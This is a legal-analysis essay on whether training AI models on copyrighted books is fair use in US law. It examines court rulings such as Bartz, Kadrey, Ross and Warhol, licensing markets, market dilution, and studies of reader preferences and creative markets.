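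Leval found the purpose highly transformative because a search tells people which books mention a subject and how often, which the books alone can't do. The limits on the snippets also mattered. Each snippet was about an eighth of a page, and Google blocked parts of every book from view. After weeks of trying, the Guild's researchers could recover no more than 16 percent of a book. Leval still said the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

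AI developers rely on Google Books more than any other decision. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a brief on AI training, formally supports neither side but mostly favours the developers. It groups Google Books with earlier decisions about software that checks student essays for plagiarism and about programmers who copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. Sag argues that in all of these cases, the copying was a technical step that did not deliver the author's expression to a new audience.

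The Supreme Court stretched the idea further in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Java case. Google used the copied code for its original purpose, letting programmers call up ready-made functions with familiar commands, but the Court still considered the use transformative because Google had moved the commands to smartphones.

### Orange Prince

By then, lower courts had often treated almost any new meaning as transformative. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist work once from her portrait of the musician Prince. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of the series, *Orange Prince*, on a commemorative cover, but paid Goldsmith nothing.

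Seven of the nine justices ruled for Goldsmith on the first factor. Justice Sotomayor accepted that Warhol's picture might carry a new message, but so do nearly all adaptations, and copyright gives the owner the right to adapt a work. If a new message were enough, a film studio could adapt a novel without paying for it. She looked at the specific use in dispute, the 2016 licence, and found that the photograph and the silkscreen served substantially the same purpose there, as portraits of Prince to accompany a magazine story about him. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the copier needs some independent justification. Warhol's soup cans were different, she wrote, because he used a soup company's label to comment on consumer culture. Justice Kagan, who like Sotomayor argued from copyright's purpose, thought the ruling would stifle new art and dissented.

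After *Warhol*, judges have two approaches that diverge when applied to AI. Under *Google Books*, a judge asks what the copies are for, and nobody reads the copies a developer makes for training. Under *Warhol*, a judge asks what purpose the resulting product serves and whether the original already serves it.

### Two rulings in one week

Anthropic and Meta both won fair use rulings on AI training in June 2025, two days apart, from different judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

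In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of books to train its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and later bought millions of printed ones, scanned them and threw away the originals. Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative". He compared Claude to an aspiring writer who reads other people's books to "turn a hard corner and create something different".

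Alsup's reasoning rested partly on the authors not having alleged that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. He wrote that they would have had a different case if it had. He never had to consider evidence like the copy of *Harry Potter* that Ahmed and colleagues later extracted from a Claude model.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found training highly transformative because people read books for entertainment or education, while they use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write computer code. The plaintiffs argued that Llama merely repackaged their books, but Meta's expert, who tried to make the models recite them, could not get any model to produce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from the books. Chhabria also had evidence of why Meta wanted books. One of Meta's expert witnesses called them "long but consistent", and an employee described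 them as the best resource the company could think of. Meta considered spending up to $100 million on licences, found that publishers generally didn't hold the right to license books for AI training, and took the books from shadow libraries.

Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a use with its own purpose, separate from training, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by the training they led to. Chhabria also gave the new purpose much less weight than Alsup did. He wrote that a transformative purpose never "automatically inoculates" a company, and that harm to the market matters more.

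### A legal search engine

The first appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite conclusion. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court decisions with headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would take legal questions in plain English and return passages from about ten million court decisions, which nobody owns.

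Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explains how Ross trained its software. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each posed a legal question and listed four to six passages from court decisions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. The trial court found the copying of 2,243 headnotes too plain for a jury to doubt.

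Ross's software never showed users a headnote. It was not generative and could only return passages from decisions, so its output contained less of anyone's protected expression than a chatbot's does, but Ross still lost. Judge Stephanos Bibas first thought a jury should decide the case, then reversed himself in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025). He found that Ross's copying had no further purpose or different character, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Ross had priced its service in line with Westlaw's and advertised the comparison, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

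Two details support the court. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function on the headnotes, so it was already using them for training. And the memo drafters relied on the headnotes because they offered "an easy way" to frame questions, which sounds much like avoiding the drudgery Souter had in mind. Ross could have paid lawyers to write its questions from the decisions themselves.

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) disagrees with the result of Bibas's ruling. He complains that the judge took care to set generative AI aside without explaining what difference it makes, and did not deal with the plagiarism software or the digitized libraries. This is a fair criticism, because those tools also copied whole texts and showed users little or nothing of them. A possible answer is that they did not compete with what they copied. Students don't buy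 a plagiarism checker instead of an essay, and Google Books can send a reader to a bookshop, but a law firm that subscribes to Ross may cancel Westlaw.

The Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely, objects to an earlier step in the decision. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that if an idea can be put in only a few ways, nobody owns the wording. A headnote has to state a rule of law accurately in about 800 characters, and Westlaw tells its editors generally to follow the court's language. There may be few good ways to do that, and if the first publisher owns them, later ones will find it harder to explain the law. Bibas had compared an editor to a sculptor who creates something by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. The comparison fits choosing which points to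 summarize better than it fits writing a single sentence that stays close to the judge's own.

### Building codes

Five months before it ruled against Ross, the Third Circuit sided with a company that had copied far more openly. UpCodes publishes building codes online. Some of these codes, which local governments have made law, include technical standards written by the American Society for Testing and Materials, a private body that sells its standards. UpCodes posted the standards word for word. In April 2026 the court agreed with a trial judge that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defense, drawing on a similar 2023 ruling in Washington, DC, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026).

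According to *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, the court saw a new purpose because UpCodes was telling people what the law is. The society writes standards so that engineers will follow good practice, but a builder reads the same words on UpCodes to find out what the city will fine him for.

Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that this decision required it to reverse Judge Bibas at once. A judge interrupted to ask about market harm. Ross had an argument, since it also helped people find the law. But Westlaw's headnotes already did that, so Ross's purpose was not new. Thomson Reuters claimed no rights in the judicial decisions themselves.

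Together the two decisions suggest that a court should not put much weight on whether users see the copied text, since UpCodes was likely to win despite showing all of it and Ross lost despite showing none.

### The case everyone is waiting for

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expect to argue over the ruling's reach almost immediately. The most likely place for that argument is Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a dozen or so combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

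In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. By 24 November they had finished their briefs, but he had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). His ruling will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Stein must follow Leval's Google Books opinion, which helps OpenAI. He must also follow a 2025 opinion in which Leval rejected the fair use defense of a website that had republished a photograph without a good reason for copying it.

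On 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the Authors Alliance as supporters of OpenAI and Microsoft. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and the screenwriters' and actors' unions support the plaintiffs.

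The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long argued that copyright leaves both people and machines free to study a work. A scholar who counts how often Dickens uses the word "fog" takes nothing Dickens owned, even if she has to copy *Bleak House* into a computer to do it. If copyright owners could forbid that copy, they would control facts about their books, though those facts legally belong to everyone. Like the Justice Department, the foundation also worries that requiring permission would leave the field to a few companies.

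The Copyright Alliance replies that training has no transformative purpose, that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older decisions, and that Google Books, Oracle and the reverse-engineering cases differ from AI on their facts. Google Books does differ from AI training. Google's index contained information about books, such as where a word appears, which doesn't enable anyone to write like a particular author. A language model also learns how writers choose and arrange words, from the sentence up to the whole document, which the Copyright Office described in 2025 as the essence of linguistic expression.

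Sag thinks claims that models "absorb" expressive value are too vague to count. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026), he argues that any single work usually has a tiny influence on a model and that the model's output typically looks nothing like the works it was trained on. This argument is persuasive for a book like *Sandman Slim*, of which Llama retained almost nothing, but less so for *Harry Potter*. Even where it holds, it shows only that the model doesn't reproduce the author's sentences, not that the product serves a different purpose from the books.

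### What a reader copies

Developers' favourite argument is that people learn to write by reading, and nobody charges them for learning. Alsup accepted this, writing that readers may have to pay for a book, but that charging them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing would be unthinkable.

The comparison with human learning is right about ideas and style, which copyright leaves free for readers and models to use, but it is much weaker on copying. A girl who reads *The Wide Window* makes no copy in the legal sense, because the law doesn't treat memory as one, while a developer makes several complete copies before training starts. In *Training on Trial*, an article comparing the two California rulings, Bruni objects that the talk of learning hides this reproduction, which is what the statute regulates.

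Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that comparing AI training to human learning helps authors more than developers, because copyright applies to people who copy in order to learn. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for their research files. Judge Leval ruled in 1992 that this was not fair use, and the Second Circuit agreed two years later. If a chemist may not copy an article to learn from it, a company that copies millions of books can hardly justify the copying as learning.

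Developers can answer that Texaco's scientists read their photocopies, which replaced extra subscriptions, while people don't read training copies. This is a good reply, but it depends on the copies having a new purpose, so it rests on Google Books and the comparison to schoolchildren adds nothing.

Models also take in and produce far more text than people do. Someone who reads a book a week would finish about 3,100 in sixty years, and would need roughly 135,000 years to read Anthropic's seven million pirated books. That person might write a novel every year or two, while a model can write for millions of people at once. Because of this, Chhabria thought teaching children to write was "not remotely like" training a model, at least in its effect on the market. The Copyright Office also said that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read.

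Scale alone doesn't make a fair purpose unfair. Google scanned 20 million books, and the court still held its use fair. Scale still matters, because copyright could safely leave learning alone when learning was slow and each learner was a possible author whom its incentive might encourage. A model learns quickly, and it isn't an author whom the incentive could encourage.

### The training step or the finished product

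The outcome often depends on which purpose a judge describes.

| Case | What the copying step was for | What the product is for | First factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books | Indexing the text | Finding books | Transformative |
| *Bartz* and *Kadrey* | Learning patterns in text | Answering questions, writing, coding | Highly transformative |
| *Ross* | Learning which passages answer a question | Legal research, as on Westlaw | Highly similar purpose |
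| *UpCodes* | Posting the codes online | Telling people what the law requires | Transformative |
| A model trained on spy novels to sell spy novels | Learning patterns in text | Entertaining readers of spy novels | No ruling yet |

Judging purpose by the training step alone can't be quite right. Software never processes a book for the reasons people read one, so all training would be transformative. Ross would then have won, and the first factor would be useless for telling one AI product from another.

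Judging by the product fits *Warhol* better, but it is difficult because ChatGPT has many uses. It may debug a program, explain a tax form or write a spy story, and the developer copied each book once for all of these. Sag would look at what users ordinarily get, which seems sensible, although he means mainly whether they get copied expression. A judge could go further and ask what people use the product for. If the companies' records show that people mostly use it for things newspapers and novels don't do, the developer has a strong claim that training the general model served a new purpose. A company that trains a model further on one publisher's thrillers to sell thrillers has a weak claim, although the mathematics is the same.

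This approach is hard on small developers, who won't always know when they train a model what people will do with it. The problem is worse with open models, because anyone can adapt them. It would be unfair to judge the original developer by every later use, so a court might hold the company that adapted the model responsible for the purpose it chose.

Bruni explains why the first factor is under such strain. In the earlier technology cases, a new purpose usually meant a new market. People who wanted to read a novel did not turn to a search index, so a judge who found a transformative purpose could be fairly confident that the author's sales were safe. A language model can have a new purpose and still produce work that competes with the books it was trained on. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads *Ross* as a warning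 for that reason. He may be right about products that replace a particular source, such as a chatbot that answers questions from one newspaper's reporting. *Ross* is a weaker guide to a general model, because Ross used material from a single service to build a rival to that service.

### Questions for a judge

A judge who has to decide the first factor could take these in order.

1. Which copies is the plaintiff suing over? A company may copy an article once to train a model and again when its chatbot fetches the page to answer a question. The judge has gone wrong if a finding about training also disposes of the fetched page, which users may well read instead of the original.
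2. What do people use the original for, and what do they use the product for? Both descriptions need the same level of detail. If a novel is "for reading" and the model is "for learning statistical relationships", every developer wins. If both are "for informing and entertaining people", none does.
3. How much of the author's expression reaches users in ordinary use? It is a mistake to treat "none" as the end of the matter, because of *Ross*. It is also a mistake to treat a passage that researchers extracted with thousands of prompts as ordinary use.
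4. Why did the copier need this work? Meta wanted books because they are long, consistent and well written. That explains why books are valuable, and it would equally explain why a publisher might charge for them. A developer has a better reason if the model needs an enormous range of text and no smaller selection would do. The warning sign is an opinion that never asks.
5. How far does the new purpose outweigh the rest? Leval and Chhabria both treated it as a matter of degree, to set against the harm to the author's market. Alsup wrote that the technology was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He may be right about the technology, but the factor concerns the use of the books, and a judge who starts praising the machine has probably stopped asking about them.

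## Measuring harm to the market for human work

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work or on the work's value. In 1985 the Supreme Court called it the most important of the four. It is also the factor most directly tied to the incentive argument for copyright, since an author who expects copying to take her sales has less reason to write another book.

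Only some losses count. A vicious parody can ruin a song and a bad review can sink a novel, but copyright law ignores both, because nobody buys the parody or the review as a replacement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California separated three harms that an author might claim from AI training:

- Copies that replace the original: a chatbot gives people the text of a book, so they don't buy it.
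- Lost licence fees: a developer trains on the book without paying for permission.
- Market dilution: a model helps people produce new books that copy nothing from the old one but compete with it for readers.

Because fair use is a defence, the developer must prove it, though the author may first have to identify the relevant markets.

### Copies that replace the original

Suppose a thriller costs $40,000 to produce, earns $10 a copy and needs 4,000 sales to break even. Everyone agrees that if readers could get its full text from a chatbot, the lost sales would count as market harm. Authors have struggled to prove that this happens. In *Kadrey*, the authors' own expert conceded that Llama would not produce any significant percentage of their books. Judge Chhabria reasoned that if Google could show scattered snippets adding up to 16 percent of a book without hurting sales, fragments of 50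 words were no threat, though he noted that a continuous block of 16 percent would be different. Some models can reproduce much longer blocks of a few famous books, so J. K. Rowling could bring better evidence than the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* did. She would still have to show that readers get the text from a chatbot instead of buying the book.

The two California judges disagreed about a simpler kind of lost sale, the copy the developer should have bought. Alsup held in *Bartz* that each pirated copy in Anthropic's library displaced demand for a copy of the authors' books, and he weighed this against Anthropic. Chhabria thought failing to make an isolated sale to an AI company could not outweigh such a transformative purpose.

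The arithmetic supports Chhabria's view, because one more sale would have brought the thriller $10 towards its $40,000. But courts also ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. If everyone who wanted a private library took it from a pirate site, the publisher would sell almost nothing. The two judges' answers differ because only Alsup treated the library as a use separate from training. Chhabria left open the possibility that a company downloading books through file sharing might help pirate sites supply other readers, which would count as harm, but the authors had no evidence that Meta had done so.

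### Licence fees and the circular argument

HarperCollins and Microsoft agreed on a price of $5,000 for the right to train on one title. If a developer trains on a thriller without asking, the novelist and her publisher can say they lost $5,000, the equivalent of 500 sales at $10 each. But they lost that fee only if the developer needed their permission, which is what the judge has to decide. Counting unpaid fees as harm would defeat every fair use defence, because a publisher could set a price of $1 for quoting a line in a review and claim each unpaid dollar as harm to its market.

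Courts have avoided this circularity in two ways. When the Second Circuit ruled against Texaco in 1994, it counted lost licensing fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, so their lost fees counted. In 2006 the same court let a publisher print small reproductions of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band, even though the copyright owner was willing to license them. It held that lost fees for a transformative use don't count, even if a market for them exists.

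Chhabria followed the approach of the poster case. The parties had argued over whether a market for training licences existed or would soon develop, but he called the question irrelevant because the market is "not one that the plaintiffs are legally entitled to monopolize". Alsup also refused to count lost fees for training licences in *Bartz*.

In *Ross*, Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Ross had the burden of proving its defence, and he ruled against it on this point because it had not shown that such a market could not exist. That is almost impossible to show about a market that may only be about to appear. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Ross first asked to license Westlaw's content, and bought its training memos from a contractor only after Thomson Reuters refused. On appeal, according to Sterne Kessler,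 Thomson Reuters argued that this purchase proved there was a market for training data, and Ross replied that nobody else had ever used headnotes to train AI. At the hearing, the appeal judges asked whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis at all.

The Third Circuit still ruled for Thomson Reuters on this point. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes, and the court did not think the lack of outside licences meant there was no market. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

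The Ross decision is consistent with the rule Chhabria applied to lost licensing fees. That rule excludes the fees only for transformative uses, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". A judge who finds training transformative ignores the fees, and a judge who doesn't is usually already close to ruling for the author, so the fees rarely change the result.

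The Copyright Office gave lost fees more weight in its May 2025 report on training. It would count unlicensed training against a developer if licences that meet the developer's needs are available. If the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, it sees no functioning market to harm. This approach resembles Wendy Gordon's account of fair use as a response to failed bargaining, and gives developers a reason to negotiate. The drawback is that one company's decision to pay becomes evidence against its rivals, even if it paid to avoid a lawsuit or get clean files quickly and did not believe it needed permission.

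Willing sellers of training licences certainly exist. Tech Policy Press describes an agency, Created By Humans, that offers authors' books for training singly or in batches, and another that sells licences to scrape YouTube videos. The article claims that such deals are eroding the fair use defence, but this calls for some caution because its author discloses having signed up with Created By Humans. Chhabria also expected licences to follow if developers lost. In his scheme, the fee compensates authors for some other harm that defeats fair use, which he thought would usually be market dilution.

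### Chhabria's case for dilution

Chhabria considered a reader who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person. The model's novel replaces the human one even if it copies none of its sentences. Courts have seldom worried about this kind of competition, because one new book that is somewhat similar to an old one takes few sales from it. But a language model can help people produce millions of competing works, each in a tiny fraction of the time the originals took. Chhabria thought the resulting loss of sales, previously too small to matter, could now decide a case.

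Meta answered that fair use has long allowed copying that leads to legitimate competition. An appeals court had excused Accolade, a games company, for copying Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games that competed with Sega's own. Chhabria found that case different because Accolade needed only the functional parts of Sega's code and gained nothing from its creative expression, whereas Llama writes better because Meta trained it on well-written books.

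In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria expected AI-generated books to harm new authors more than famous ones, since they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed or selling enough to keep writing. He thought AI threatened news reports and gardening guides more than novels, because people read news and guides mainly for information and may not care who wrote them.

Chhabria also set a demanding comparison, asking how authors would fare if developers had trained language models without copyrighted books, rather than if the models didn't exist. A model trained only on public domain books could still produce novels quickly, though he presumed it would be much worse at it.

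The thirteen authors lost because they had hardly argued any of this. Their complaint didn't mention dilution, and their main evidence was an expert's brief discussion of reports that AI books were flooding Amazon. Chhabria asked whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with Sarah Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence, how many sales they took, and how much smaller the threat would be if Meta had not trained Llama on copyrighted books. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales. That finding covered only a short period after the release, so it is weak evidence about the next ten years, but the authors had no evidence to counter it.

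The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* gives the dilution theory some indirect support. Montgomery-Reeves notes that some law firms left Westlaw for Ross, whose output contained none of Thomson Reuters's expression, and authors lose readers in the same way under dilution. But Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross, unlike the companies in the larger cases, copied legal summaries with little creativity in them and competed directly with the company that owned them. It is also easier to trace subscribers lost to one rival built on the owner's material than readers lost to many anonymous books.

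### The schoolchildren

Alsup rejected dilution in *Bartz*. The authors feared that Claude would produce an "explosion of competing works", but he thought their complaint was no different from objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well". In his view, copyright exists to advance original works, not to protect authors from competition.

Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching pupils to write is good if copyright exists to give the public more books. A teacher whose pupils grow up to write fifty thrillers has served readers, and the established thriller writer has no claim against her. The comparison is much weaker if copyright exists to encourage people to write, because the thrillers a model produces may discourage the pupils from starting.

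Chhabria objected to Alsup's comparison because of quantity, but quantity alone doesn't settle their disagreement. Suppose cheap schooling produced as many competing novels as a language model does. Few people would think the schools owed novelists money, although every novelist would earn less. The cases differ because the developer copied whole novels, while the schools presumably bought theirs. If a developer bought every book it used, Alsup's comparison would look stronger, and authors would have to rely on the market dilution argument alone.

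### The Copyright Office's version

The Copyright Office had endorsed dilution before either judge ruled. It released its report as a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, and the President dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. The Office admitted being in "uncharted territory". It argued mainly from the wording of the statute, which covers any "effect" on the potential market, not only sales lost to infringing copies. It expected that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels went on sale, people would buy fewer of the human-written ones used as training data. Unlike Chhabria, it discussed imitation of an author's style as a form of dilution.

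The Office also pointed to royalty pools. A music streaming service typically sets aside part of its revenue and divides it by share of plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to divide and listeners play musicians' songs 250 million times, so each play earns 0.4 cents. If listeners also play AI songs 25 million times, the same $1 million is spread over 275 million plays, at about 0.36 cents each. The musicians lose about 9 percent of their income from the service, although their songs are played as often as before. The service can measure this dilution from its records. It could prevent the loss by paying nothing for AI songs, so part of the harm comes from the payment rule.

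### Whether the Constitution allows it

Matthew Sag and other law professors who filed a brief in *Kadrey* reject the dilution theory, arguing that a model's output can cause relevant harm only if it infringes. On their view, an author doesn't own the idea of a thriller about a missing submarine, so losing readers to another one is ordinary competition. Chhabria replied that the fourth factor aims to protect the incentive to create, and that lost sales weaken it whether or not the competing book infringes. That reasoning alone would also count sales lost to new human novels or television, but his theory is limited by the requirement that the competition come from copying the author's book.

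Edward Lee goes further, contending that the theory is unconstitutional, partly because Congress may give authors rights only in their own writings. A separate objection rests on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has said that copyright can coexist with free speech largely because it leaves ideas free and allows fair use. If judges count sales lost to books that share only a genre with the plaintiff's, other people's lawful speech makes the developer's copying illegal. For example, romance novels that people write with a model would strengthen a romance novelist's case against its developer.

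One reply is that no order in such a case would forbid anyone to publish a romance novel. The developer would have to pay for the copies it made or train on something else. Fair use also already depends on how other people behave, such as whether readers treat a photocopy as a substitute for a subscription. But the Court said in *Eldred* that copyright law escapes closer First Amendment review when Congress keeps to its "traditional contours". Fair use is one of those contours, and no court had counted dilution before. A judge who counted it would be narrowing fair use in a new way, without any action by Congress.

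The constitutional objection seems strongest against an order that takes a model away from the public because of what its users lawfully write. It is much weaker against a requirement to pay for copying books, which copyright law has always been able to impose. A judge who considers the constitutional question serious could avoid it by deciding the case on other grounds, as courts usually try to do.

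### A thriller with 5,000 buyers

How much dilution it takes to stop a book depends on how close the book already was to failing. If the thriller would have sold 5,000 copies without competition from AI titles, it can lose 1,000 buyers and still cover its $40,000. Once AI titles take more than a fifth of its buyers, it no longer pays. For a book with expected sales S, profit per copy m and upfront cost F, the share of buyers it can lose is

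1 − F / (m × S)

Cheap competition may also force the publisher to cut the price, which raises the number of copies it needs.

| Expected sales without AI titles | Profit per copy | Copies needed | Share of buyers it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | $10 | 4,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | $10 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | $9 | 4,445 | 11% |
| 5,000 | $8 | 5,000 | None |
| 7,000 | $10 | 4,000 | 43% |

A $2 price cut hurts the thriller as much as losing a fifth of its readers, but a study that counts only copies sold would miss that harm. The table also supports Chhabria's guess about lesser-known writers, since the book that expects 4,200 sales fails after losing one reader in twenty.

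The novelist may use AI too. If it helps her and her editor cut the cost of the thriller from $40,000 to $32,000, she needs 3,200 sales to break even, so she can lose 36 percent of her buyers before she loses money. Evidence that AI titles take sales from human novels therefore doesn't by itself show that fewer human novels will appear.

### What readers prefer

AI titles can draw readers away from human-written books only if people like them well enough. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this with literary writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of leading American creative writing programmes, and asked each to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. The 50 authors included Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The researchers gave the same task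 to three models available at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A group of 516 college-educated general readers and the same 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The two groups made 10,920 choices in total about which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

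When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, by odds of about six to one on style and eight to one on quality. General readers had no clear preference on style but preferred the machine's writing on quality. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After that, the trained writers chose the machine's passage 74 percent of the time on style and 58 percent on quality, and general readers chose it 80 and 70 percent of the time. On quality, the machine's passages were preferred in more than half of the comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors.

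The further training also removed most signs that a machine had written the text. A leading detection program flagged 97 percent of the passages from the first round as machine-written, and 3 percent of those from the second. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276. The median, $81, is about 0.3 percent of what the writers in the study would charge for a manuscript of that length, but it excludes the cost of turning raw output into a novel.

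*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion analysis with 131 general readers. It used the same 28 trained writers, so it doesn't independently confirm the first result. Those writers preferred human passages 82.7 percent of the time at first, but preferred machine passages 62 percent of the time after the models were trained further. After learning what they had chosen, many of the 21 writers interviewed said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and they saw the models as a threat to their livelihoods.

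These experiments are good evidence that readers will accept machine prose, but they didn't measure whether readers would buy a book of it. The 450-word passages didn't require the models to sustain a plot for 300 pages. The human competitors were also imitators, so the models beat someone writing like Margaret Atwood rather than Atwood herself, and many of her readers want a book by her. General readers also agreed very little with one another about which passages were better. But the experiments used models from 2024, and later ones are much more capable.

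The passages imitated an author's style without copying sentences, and copyright doesn't protect style, so they count against a developer only if courts accept the theory of market dilution. But the experiment comes closer than anything else to the comparison Chhabria asked for, because the researchers could see how much better a model wrote after training on an author's books. The first-round models had probably already been trained on many copyrighted novels, so the gap shows the effect of concentrated training on one author, not of training on books in general.

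### Books, pictures and songs on sale

Market data show that the supply of books has grown, with little displacement of human work so far. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon have roughly tripled since 2020, but Reimers and Waldfogel found that readers used AI books less than other books and that established authors kept up their output. Authors' incomes may still have fallen, since an author can keep writing a book a year while earning less from each.

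Displacement is clearest in pictures and freelance work. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam, in a 2025 study of a large online image marketplace, found that supply rose sharply after the site admitted AI pictures, while the number of images made without AI fell. Buyers gained from the wider choice. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the job site Upwork before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those in exposed occupations such as writing and editing took about 2 percent fewer jobs a month than others and earned about 5 percent less. These effects are small and come from early models. They also reflect lost commissions, such as future work a copywriter would have done for a client, whereas the fourth factor concerns the market for existing works that the developer copied.

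In recorded music, AI-generated tracks make up a large share of new uploads but get very little of the listening. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks each day, about a third of all new uploads. They drew about half a percent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those streams fraudulent. Global recorded music revenue grew 4.8 percent in 2024, to $29.6 billion, according to the industry body IFPI. This growth doesn't rule out harm, because revenue might have grown faster without AI songs, but the royalty pool had lost very little to them by late 2025.

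Surveys mostly measure creators' fear of harm. In a University of Cambridge study published in November 2025, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. About half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 85 percent expected it to reduce their future income, and 39 percent said it had already reduced their income, partly through the loss of other work that supported their novels. The last figure measures reported harm, but it relies on novelists' own judgments of the cause, and those who feel threatened are probably more likely to answer such a survey. CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, commissioned a 2024 forecast that music creators would have 24 percent of their revenue at risk by 2028. Such a forecast depends on its assumptions, and a court would likely call it speculation, as the trial judge did with the studios' predictions about the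 Betamax.

None of these sources shows AI titles taking a fifth of the buyers of an ordinary human novel, but they don't rule it out, since most cover the first three years of a technology that has kept improving.

### One book among 200,000

Suppose better evidence shows that the thriller lost 1,200 buyers to AI titles, so it sells 3,800 copies and falls $2,000 short. The novelist still has to connect that loss to the copying of her book, and sales figures can't establish that connection.

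If the developer had left out every copyrighted book, its model would write clumsier thrillers, which would perhaps take only 500 of her buyers. She would sell 4,500 copies and make a $5,000 profit. Copying all the books therefore took 700 sales from her and turned a profitable novel into a failure. If the developer had left out only her thriller, the model would be practically the same, the AI thrillers would be just as good, and she would still lose about 1,200 buyers.

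Nearly all the harm from copying the novelist's book falls on other authors. Books3 contained 196,640 titles. If each contributed equally to the 700 sales she lost, the copy of her own thriller cost her 0.0036 of a sale, or about four cents. But her thriller also helped the model compete with every other author. If each of them lost 700 sales in the same way, her book's share of their combined losses is about 700 sales, or $7,000.

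The fair use statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", meaning the particular work that was copied. Each developer can truthfully say of any novel that copying one more harms nobody. Sag's point that any single work has a tiny influence on a model supports this argument.

Chhabria avoids the problem by using a model trained on no copyrighted books as the comparison. He could rely on the Supreme Court's instruction to consider what would happen if the defendant's sort of conduct became "unrestricted and widespread". Without that instruction, a person who photocopied one chapter would always win, because copying one chapter does not ruin a publisher. In most earlier cases, though, widespread copying meant many people copying the same work, not one company copying many works that belong to other people. Extending the instruction to cover this seems reasonable, because otherwise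 a developer would be safer the more books it copied, but an appeals court could refuse to do so.

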